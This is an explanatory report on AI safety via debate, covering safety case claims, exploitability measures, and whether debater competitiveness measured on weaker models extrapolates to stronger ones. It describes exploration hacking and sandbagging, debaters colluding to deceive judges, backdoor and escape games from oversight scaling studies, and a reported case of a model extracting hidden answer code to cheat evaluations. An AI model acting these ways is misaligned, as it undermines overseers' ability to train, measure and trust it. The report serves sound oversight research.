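# Extrapolating evidence of debater competitiveness from weaker AI models to stronger ones

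## What a debate-based safety case requires of the debaters

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. Training rewards the winner, which pushes both systems towards whatever wins debates. Supporters hope that honesty wins, since a debater that lies gives its opponent something to expose. This depends on the debaters being good at debating. Much of the evidence on how good they are comes from models weaker than the one a developer wants to deploy, and it is not obvious that this evidence applies to the stronger model.

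### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the simplest version of debate. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's payoff is its probability of winning, and the other's is one minus that probability.

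The 2018 paper's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob if the debate ended there. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections, and the judge only has to rule on its last point rather than consider everything about both places. This keeps debates short enough to judge, but it also makes the verdict depend on which objections the debaters know about and raise. If Alice had not known about the passport, or had kept quiet about it, the judge would have picked Bali.

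Training uses self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other, much as the Go program AlphaZero improved by playing itself. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also give a result from complexity theory that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by hearing a debate with optimal play, but only questions in NP by checking a single unopposed argument. PSPACE includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

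The result assumes optimal play, but the paper concedes that no trained system plays optimally. It expresses the hope that nearly optimal debaters would also try to be honest, but calls this hope "far from a solid argument". It also describes how training could fail after initially succeeding. Both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none left, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

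### The safety case sketch of May 2025

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. The most detailed attempt at one for debate is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet, and in places the box for evidence is blank.

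The system they imagine is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The worry is sabotage, for instance through false results. The argument that the agent will not do serious damage has four key claims:

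1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past a somewhat larger bound ε, because developers go on training the system on the work it does there.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

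An equilibrium is a pair of debater policies in which neither debater could raise its expected payoff by switching to another policy. In an approximate equilibrium, neither could raise it by more than a small amount. A policy here is a trained model's behaviour across all debates, not its moves in a single debate. A global equilibrium excludes pairs that are stable only against small policy changes, where a debater could do better by debating quite differently.

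Claim 1 states what the case requires of the debaters, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Claim 2 is conditional on equilibrium, so even a flawless proof that equilibrium debaters are honest gives no information about two models that settled short of equilibrium. Claim 3 only preserves an error rate that the earlier claims established.

Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three subclaims, with very uneven support. One is that an efficient pair of equilibrium models exists, so that debaters with realistic amounts of compute could play this way. They want a mathematical proof of this. Another is that training has converged to a local equilibrium. The evidence for this would be diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable.

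The remaining subclaim, that this local equilibrium is most likely an approximate global one, is by far the hardest to support. Known algorithms can solve games of this type in polynomial time when the game is small enough to write out as a table, but a natural-language debate is too large for that. Ordinary gradient descent might get stuck at a local optimum, and the authors have no good evidence that it would not. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training to manipulate the updates it receives, because the system is not *extremely* superhuman. They expect the main danger to be exploration hacking, but describe this ranking as mostly a hunch.

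*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so a debater that never makes a certain winning rebuttal will never learn to make it, however long training runs. Sandbagging usually means deliberate underperformance on a test, and the paper notes that exploration hacking amounts to sandbagging the training process itself. Its definition is a little wider, since it also covers a model that earns high reward while steering training towards behaviour it prefers. The paper names debate-based safety cases among the arguments that exploration hacking could undermine.

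Exploration hacking defeats the evidence for convergence. Reward plateaus both when two debaters have run out of better strategies and when they are avoiding them, so a developer can't tell the two cases apart from the training curve. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model is not passing up substantial reward from strategies it left untried. It lists several ways to seek them, such as training one debater further against a frozen copy of the other, but says that nobody currently knows how to get robust ones. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* goes further and treats blocking exploration hacking as essentially the whole convergence requirement. Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques.

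### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues had in mind a particular set of rules, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published soon afterwards in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The rules address the obfuscated arguments problem, a failure of earlier debate designs. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two big primes. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly show that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false, but he cannot find out which one without factoring the number, which would take unreasonably long. Under the older rules he must pick a claim to attack, and he will probably pick a true one.

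Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that subclaim until the last round, which is decided by human judgement. Alice earns reward when she correctly says whether a probability is too high or too low. In the prime-number case, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over all the intervals. If Alice does not know where the flaw is either, she cannot reliably say which of his probabilities is wrong, and she earns almost no reward.

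The method relies on a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of its individual subclaims change the conclusion with probability at most ρ times ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do; this argument is stable with ρ = 4. A long proof in which every step must hold is much less stable. The method needs stability to be useful, because an honest prover who has only unstable arguments may lose. It is still safe without stability, since an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average.

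The theorem establishes soundness by showing that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her reward down unless her answers are correct, and it bounds the compute he needs relative to hers. With q subclaims per round, the bound grows in proportion to q·2^(3q). Because this is exponential in q, the paper holds q constant. Going from two subclaims per round to five multiplies the bound by 1,280. The sketch required a Bob who needs only a polynomial factor more compute than Alice. The theorem meets that requirement as the problem gets longer, but not as the number of subclaims grows. The current version of the paper, dated July 2026, corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from its first definition of stability.

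Two details of the mathematics bear directly on claim 1. First, the proof shows that a good Bob of modest size exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, since each step needs access to the true answers. Whether training would find such a Bob remains open. Second, the theorem's guarantee requires the debaters to be very close to equilibrium. The theorem concerns an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. It guarantees correct answers with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that each player is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best payoff, where d is the number of levels of recursion. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the guaranteed probability is above 90%, but the permitted shortfall is under 0.00008 in a game where the largest single reward is about 1. A practical training run may do well with far looser play, but the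 theorem does not cover that case.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because only a truthful Alice can keep it above a known threshold. This holds only when Bob plays close to his best. If he plays badly or leaves false claims unchallenged, a dishonest Alice can score just as well.

### Competitiveness and exploitability

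"Debater competitiveness" is a working term for what claim 1 requires of the two models: they are about evenly matched, each plays close to the best play available to it against its opponent, and neither holds back. The literature also uses "competitive" in another sense. When Irving and colleagues want safe approaches to be "competitive with unsafe alternatives", they mean that a developer who trains by debate should not end up with a weaker or more expensive system than one who does not. A method could be competitive in this second sense even if its debaters are not competitive in the first, and vice versa.

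None of the three parts can stand in for the others. Two copies of one model are evenly matched by construction, and in a symmetric game they will each win half their debates whether they are superb or hopeless. Near-best play does not secure an even match either. A small model may do everything it can against a much larger one and still lose to lies it is unable to refute, which is why Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on agents of roughly equal strength. (Self-play with shared weights takes care of most of this, though going first or second may still be an advantage.)

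In principle, requiring near-best play also requires effort, since a debater that withholds a winning rebuttal is not playing its best. But nobody can compute the best play available to a language model, so developers have to estimate it by training the model. If the model holds back during training, the estimate will be too low.

Exploitability puts a number on the second part. Let u(A, B) be the probability that A wins when policy A debates policy B. Each debater's gap is the most it could gain by switching policy while the other stays fixed:

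B's gap = u(A, B) − min over B′ of u(A, B′)

A's gap = max over A′ of u(A′, B) − u(A, B)

Each player's gap measures how exploitable the other player is, and both gaps are zero at an exact equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for research on games, combines the two gaps into one figure by averaging them, while *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger one.

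Suppose debaters A and B each win 50% of their debates, so A's winning probability, u(A, B), is 0.5. A developer freezes A and keeps training B against it until B wins 90%. A's winning probability has dropped to 0.1, so the original B's gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The original B was winning four fewer debates in every ten than it could have, which the even score didn't show. If A's gap were 0.1, the average gap would be 0.25 and the maximum 0.4. The maximum seems the better measure for a safety case, because one badly underperforming debater is enough for the other to lie successfully.

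*Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains why this test is feasible in large games. Once one player's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the other player faces an ordinary single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning can work on. Training that player gives an approximate best response, which, sampling error aside, can only underestimate the gap. The retrained B found a gap of 0.4, so the true gap is at least that large, and a better-trained B might have found 0.45. A large measured gap is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a small one is reassuring only to the extent that the retrained opponent searched thoroughly for better strategies.

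The two gaps also connect to the Stackelberg equilibrium in the prover-estimator theorem. If both are small, then B is close to its best response to A, and A is close to the best that a player who commits first could do, falling short by at most the sum of the two gaps. So a developer who could establish that the true gaps are small would have most of what claim 1 needs, though measuring small gaps would establish less.

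### From weaker models to a stronger one

Suppose a developer runs this test on three successive models and finds gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, halving each time. The developer might then want to use an extrapolated gap of 0.05 in the safety case for a fourth, more capable model. Retraining an opponent against that model may be expensive, or the developer may want to know before training starts whether debate is likely to work. AISI has acknowledged that much more capable models may need different types of arguments and evidence. The extrapolation from the first three models to the fourth is justified only if four premises hold.

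The measured gap has to mean the same thing for each model. A gap of 0.1 on the third model is informative because the retrained opponent could find most of A's weaknesses. If the fourth model debates in subtler ways and the developer puts the same effort into retraining, the measured gap may shrink because the opponent misses more of the weaknesses. An even win rate can mislead in the same way, since equally matched debaters can have any level of skill.

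The trend also has to continue. Three points fit a halving curve, but they also fit a curve that levels off at 0.08, which would never reach the required gap if the safety case needs one well below that. The premise is most plausible when the new model is only slightly beyond the range of the old ones and was trained in the same kind of way.

The extrapolation also requires the fourth model to try as hard as the first three. Unlike the other premises, this one concerns what the model is disposed to do, and dispositions may not change smoothly with capability. The first three models may have debated at full strength because they were not capable of doing anything else. If the fourth can recognise that it is in training and has some reason to hold back, their results are not evidence that it will debate at full strength. Worse, the error would make the model look more competitive than it is.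 If a developer retrains a copy of the fourth model as the opponent and the copy also holds back, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one, and the reading of 0.05 will seem to confirm the trend.

Finally, the judge and the questions have to stay comparable. The function u depends on both, so replacing either one changes the game, and the gaps measured earlier describe only the old game. Keeping the same judge does not fully solve this, since the difference in ability between debater and judge grows as the debaters improve. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped on code and logic tasks only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers training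 on feedback from an AI judge, an additional rebuttal turn seemed to help more when the judge was weaker. The questions also change, because a developer tests weak models on problems with known answers but wants the strong model for problems that nobody has answered yet.

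## Fitting debate skill against general capability

A developer could extrapolate from weaker debaters to a stronger one by plotting debate skill against general capability and extending the curve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is the clearest attempt at this. It ran debates and three other games with up to 14 language models and fitted a line to the results of each game. The debate results are encouraging about judges but contain almost no evidence on debater competitiveness, because the ratings compare debaters only with judges, not with other debaters.

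### From win rates to a fitted curve

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They pair every model as Guard with every model as Houdini and record how often the Guard wins. This gives a square table, the win-rate matrix, with one cell for each pairing. If Guard i wins 15 of 20 games against Houdini j, the cell P_ij is 0.75. Each model then gets two Elo ratings, E_G for its play as Guard and E_H for its play as Houdini. The ratings predict the Guard's chance of winning:

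P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal Elo ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. The fitted ratings are those that make the observed results most probable, and the confidence intervals come from resampling the data 200 times. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Elo ratings can therefore show that one model outplays another, but not how far either is from the best possible play, which exploitability tests are meant to estimate.

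For the capability axis they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their models run from Llama 3.2 3B, at 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, at 1377. They then relate skill at the game (the domain rating) to this general rating, g, by a line with a floor and a ceiling:

- domain rating = floor, if g ≤ g₁
- domain rating = floor + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂
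- domain rating = ceiling, if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game meaningfully. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points of domain rating. Above g₂, more capability makes no difference, just as two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw.

Most sets of models will not cover all three stretches, so the authors compare four candidate curves. One is a plain straight line, with two parameters. Adding only a floor or only a ceiling takes a third parameter, and the full curve has four. They choose between them with the Akaike information criterion:

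AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting curve of that type. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

The method was first tried on Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by moving to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then levelled off once models had found the optimal strategy, which can be confirmed by checking their programs against it. Nobody can work out the optimal strategy for debate, so if debaters' ratings levelled off, it could mean that they had reached the best play available or that they all had the same weakness.

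### Whom the debate ratings compare

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, with Alice going first. A judge then reads the transcript and picks a winner. If the question is about a text, the judge cannot see that text. Engels and colleagues took 20 question-answer pairs from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; QuALITY, which has questions about long texts; PrOntoQA, which tests formal reasoning; and BoolQ, which has yes/no questions.

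On TruthfulQA, debater ratings stay about constant as general capability rises, while judge ratings increase. The authors found similar trends on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. They describe both debater and judge ratings as mostly flat on BoolQ, although in an appendix they call the trends similar across datasets. They consider the pattern promising because it suggests that a model specialised in judging may remain effective even when the debaters are extremely persuasive.

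In the appendix, the debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who wins by picking the correct answer. Each cell of the matrix pairs one judge model with one debater model, which implies that the same model argues both sides, though the paper never states this outright. A debater's rating therefore measures how often judges go wrong after hearing two copies of that model argue, not how well the model would do against a different debater.

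The debater ratings could be flat because a more capable model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. If these gains cancel, the judge is correct as often as before. Engels and colleagues call the flat line an expected result of the adversarial nature of debate.

The same cancellation would hide debaters that hold back. Suppose for simplicity that a judge's accuracy depends only on the difference in strength between the honest and the dishonest argument. If both copies withhold their best arguments to the same degree, the difference is unchanged and so is the rating. If only the dishonest copy holds back, judges are right more often and the debater rating falls. If only the honest copy holds back, judges are wrong more often and the rating rises, as if the model had become more deceptive. A flat rating is therefore consistent with debaters at full strength, debaters that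 are no better than their predecessors, and debaters that are much better but hide it equally on both sides.

The paper explicitly makes a closely related assumption, that both debaters will "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate", and notes that advanced agents might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. It leaves this problem out of scope, which is reasonable for a study of judges. But a safety case needs evidence that the debaters will actually compete, and using the paper's trend as that evidence would be circular.

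Another mismatch is that Engels and colleagues prompted existing models without training them to debate, partly because many of the models are proprietary and outsiders cannot fine-tune them. How a prompted model debates may be a poor guide to how it would debate after the training that a safety case relies on.

The debate experiment also used only 20 questions. If each pairing debated each question once, a single cell of the matrix would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which is nearly 80 Elo points when the two sides are evenly matched. Pooling results over the 13 models averages out much of the noise in individual verdicts, but it doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions, since every model debated the same ones.

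The best-known result from the debate experiment, a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 Elo, comes from a calculation about nested oversight. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. With n steps, each step covers 1/n of the gap in general rating, and the overall success rate is the product of the success probabilities of the steps. Engels and colleagues tried every n from 1 to 20 and reported the best result. At the same 400 Elo gap, they got 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

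Debate's large apparent lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. As the paper points out, the curve for debate converges to about 50%. The figure also gives no evidence of how often debaters play competitively.

The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings span only 274 points, so two models 400 points apart cannot both lie within the measured range. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue and that no rating reaches a ceiling. If debater ratings do stay flat, a single step of oversight depends only on the judge's rating, regardless of the debater's general capability. That would be very convenient for oversight, but the evidence for it extends only to a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025.

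### Two curves that agree on every measurement

Even if researchers corrected the comparison by matching different debater models against each other in front of one judge, and got ratings that reflect debating skill, they would still have to choose a curve to fit those ratings against general capability. An invented example shows how much can depend on that choice.

The models in the example have general ratings from 1000 to 1300, and debate skill rises by half a point for each point of general rating. One curve continues in a straight line indefinitely, while the other levels off at a general rating of 1350, just beyond the strongest model tested.

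| General rating | Debate rating, straight line | Debate rating, levelling off at 1350 |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1300 | 150 | 150 |
| 1350 | 175 | 175 |
| 1400 | 200 | 175 |
| 1700 | 350 | 175 |

The two curves agree on all the data, but at a general capability of 1700 their predicted debate ratings differ by 175 points. If the other curve is correct, a developer who trusted the straight line would expect the model to score 50% against an opponent with a debate rating of 350, when its expected score is actually 27%.

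The Akaike criterion does not help here. Both curves fit the data equally well, so ln L is the same, but the curve with a ceiling has one extra parameter. The criterion therefore favors the straight line by 2 points, and would do so wherever the bend was beyond 1300. It weighs fit against complexity on the available data, which contain no information about the bend, and testing more models between 1000 and 1300 would not add any.

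A developer could fit the curve without the strongest model and check whether it predicts that model's result. Passing this check supports a short extrapolation better than a long one. In the example, a line fitted up to 1250 predicts the result at 1300 perfectly but is 175 points off at 1700. At 1400 the two curves are only 25 points apart, and even a curve that levelled off at 1300 would be 50 points below the line, for an expected score of 43%. A sudden fall in effort, unlike a plateau, could produce a much larger gap over the same distance.

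The flat debater ratings that Engels and colleagues found carry the opposite risk. In their model, ratings may stay flat permanently, with α equal to zero, or they may start to climb once models pass g₁. If every model tested is below g₁, the data would look the same in both cases. A developer who assumed that ratings stay flat could then underestimate a debater that is much better at misleading judges than any model in the data.

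Their backdoor game shows another way a trend can mislead. A Houdini has to insert a flaw that makes a program give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chooses. The program must still pass its original tests and get past the Guard's inspection. More capable Houdinis won more often because they more often wrote functioning code. Among the backdoors that worked, theirs were no harder to detect. Once nearly every model can write functioning code, the curve should flatten unless models also get better at hiding backdoors.

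Debate could easily behave the same way. Weak models may gain a lot from following the rules and reading the question correctly, and strong ones from finding the one false step in a long argument. There is no particular reason to expect the slope measured for the first kind of improvement to hold for the second.

### Predicting task performance from smaller models

Extrapolation is hard even for ordinary benchmarks, where there is no opponent and usually no suspicion that the model is holding back. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

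Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps might be artefacts of the metric. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that metrics such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right, and a model gets each token right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the success rate rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone who saw only the success rate might think the last model had acquired a new ability.

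Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some of the smoother metrics do not measure the ability in question. On a multiple-choice test, the ability is to tell right options from wrong ones. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a model's probabilities, can improve without any gain in that ability. Take two models that ignore the question, on a test with four options that are correct equally often. One always puts all its probability on option A, and the other always gives 25% to each option. Their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75 (lower is better), but neither model has learned anything about which answer is right. Their conclusion, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes it, is that abilities appear once pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics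 do not make the tipping point go away. (Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text.)

A safety case for debate depends on the judge's verdicts, which are all or nothing, so smooth improvement in some underlying quantity is not enough. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer might foresee a jump in win rates by tracking a quantity such as the probability that a debater produces the decisive rebuttal. But the developer has to know which rebuttal is decisive, and this is feasible on test questions with known answers but much harder on open questions.

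In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often smooth fits work across 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted task performance from pretraining loss. On 18 tasks (39%), performance lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

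They also found that apparently minor choices could change the results. On the question-answering task CoQA, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training corpora looked better. On another task, CommonsenseQA, performance followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, although both trained models on the same corpus. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices.

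Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ, one of the four datasets in the debate experiment, looked trendless in one study and had a visible trend in the other. They attributed the missing trend to models that covered too narrow a range of loss. A narrow range may also explain why Engels and colleagues saw mostly flat BoolQ ratings, though their task and capability axis differ enough that this is only a guess.

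The 39% comes from one earlier study's results on existing benchmarks, so it is not the probability that a debate trend will hold up. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make such fits more reliable, and they advise researchers to verify a trend in their own setting before relying on it. Even a good fit on TruthfulQA would therefore be weak evidence about debates on research questions.

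According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The same review reports that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even when they differ in size and architecture, provided that their pretraining data are the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Differences in pretraining data may explain the discrepancy. Even then, pretraining loss would be of little use to a developer, because successive models usually differ in their pretraining data and the loss does not measure the effects of debate training, which comes after pretraining.

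A possible way around this is to predict a task-specific loss, such as one based on the probability the model gives the correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that this requires a closed set of answers, and that it remains unclear whether such a loss tracks the performance people care about. A debate speech has no closed set of correct answers, so the approach is hard to apply to debate.

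### Placing a new model on the capability axis

All of these fits need a value for the new model's general capability. Chatbot Arena provides one, but it measures which answers people prefer, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some odd results among their weaker models. An obvious alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons from a suite of software tasks, but in June 2026 it had serious trouble doing so for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

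METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
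|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Even the model's rank was uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest estimate is more than 20 times as large.

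Suppose that debate ratings rose by 30 points with each doubling of the time horizon. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so the predicted debate rating would shift by about 137 points depending on how the evaluators scored cheating. That is the difference between an expected score of 50% and one of 31%, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

METR made a rough judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems sensible for METR's purpose, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model follows a trend cannot use that same trend to estimate the model's capability.

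The time-horizon axis is also uneven at levels where measurement is easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. If debate skill improved steadily with underlying ability, a plot against time horizons would show it nearly levelling off between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbing again. A researcher with data only from that range could wrongly conclude that debate skill had reached a ceiling.

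METR has since extended its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes these capabilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

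In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees a similar gap inside AI companies. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter research tasks than benchmark extrapolations imply. He compares benchmark tasks with messier real work, so part of the gap may come from measuring different things.

This split between kinds of task is a problem for debate. Scoring philosophical arguments is close to what a judge does, and a debater also has to know which of its arguments are good. A single capability score that mostly reflects coding could place a new model far along the axis even if its ability to argue has improved much less. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a more relevant test, a dataset of conceptual arguments, as one of its five tasks. Scores on such a dataset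 would probably make a better axis for debate than coding horizons, although a model can be good at rating arguments without making its best ones in a debate.

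## Debate experiments with debaters and judges of different strength

Several research groups have varied the strength of the debaters or the judge and recorded the outcomes. On the whole, their experiments suggest that debate can help a weak judge reach better verdicts. They provide much less evidence on debater competitiveness, because few matched debaters against each other and none trained an opponent specifically to test how exploitable a debater was.

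### Better verdicts, stronger debaters and best play

Papers on debate tend to measure one of three quantities and draw conclusions about another. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. The win rate between debaters is how often one model beats another in front of the same judge. Claim 1 of the safety case depends on the third quantity, closeness to best play, which exploitability tests estimate.

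A debater's win rate, the accuracy of the judge, and how close the debater is to its best play can change independently. A model that sounds more confident on whichever side it argues may win most debates against its predecessor, yet leave judges no more accurate when it debates a copy of itself, and still be far from its best play. Replacing the judge with a better one can also raise judge accuracy without any change in the debaters.

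It also matters whether the debaters were trained to debate or only prompted. A prompted debater is an existing model told to argue for a side, using whatever skills its earlier training gave it. Claim 1 is about models whose training rewarded them for winning. A prompted model may debate badly just because it was never trained to debate, while a trained one may have learned tricks that no prompted model would use.

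### Debates about hidden stories

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. In the design described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote verified passages from it, but the judge cannot see the story. The comparison condition is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time.

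*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested 23 debaters made by prompting GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral. Some wrote several arguments and submitted the one that a judge model rated highest. All 23 first competed against each other to get Elo ratings, then each debated a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The most persuasive debaters were comparatively better at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which would explain why the gains in persuasiveness on the two sides did not cancel out. This is good evidence that win rates and judge accuracy can rise together, at least when the debaters can quote a text that the judge has not read.

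*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see all the information, again with prompted debaters. According to Elasky's summary, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Judge accuracy also depended much less clearly on how persuasive the debaters were. This is probably because a strong debater can help a judge who cannot see the story just by finding the right quotation, whereas a judge with all the information needs help with the reasoning.

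In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael returned to QuALITY, with two possible answers per question, and found that training the debaters raised judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan's attempt in 2023 had produced no significant increase. Arnesen and colleagues expected better debaters to keep producing better verdicts as long as models' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their general skill at arguing. A developer would have to assume nearly the same thing about the next model, and a result from one round of training cannot establish it.

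### A capability floor for judges

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal; post rewritten 7 June 2026) is the most systematic comparison of debater–judge pairs. It concludes that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain capability level.

In the debate protocol, a proposer answers a question and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the answer is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer chooses an answer and defends it without a critic. In another baseline, the judge sees only the proposer's answer. The debaters were prompted and received no reward for winning.

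They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for the "correct" verdict combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the F1 for the "incorrect" verdict. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.608 but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

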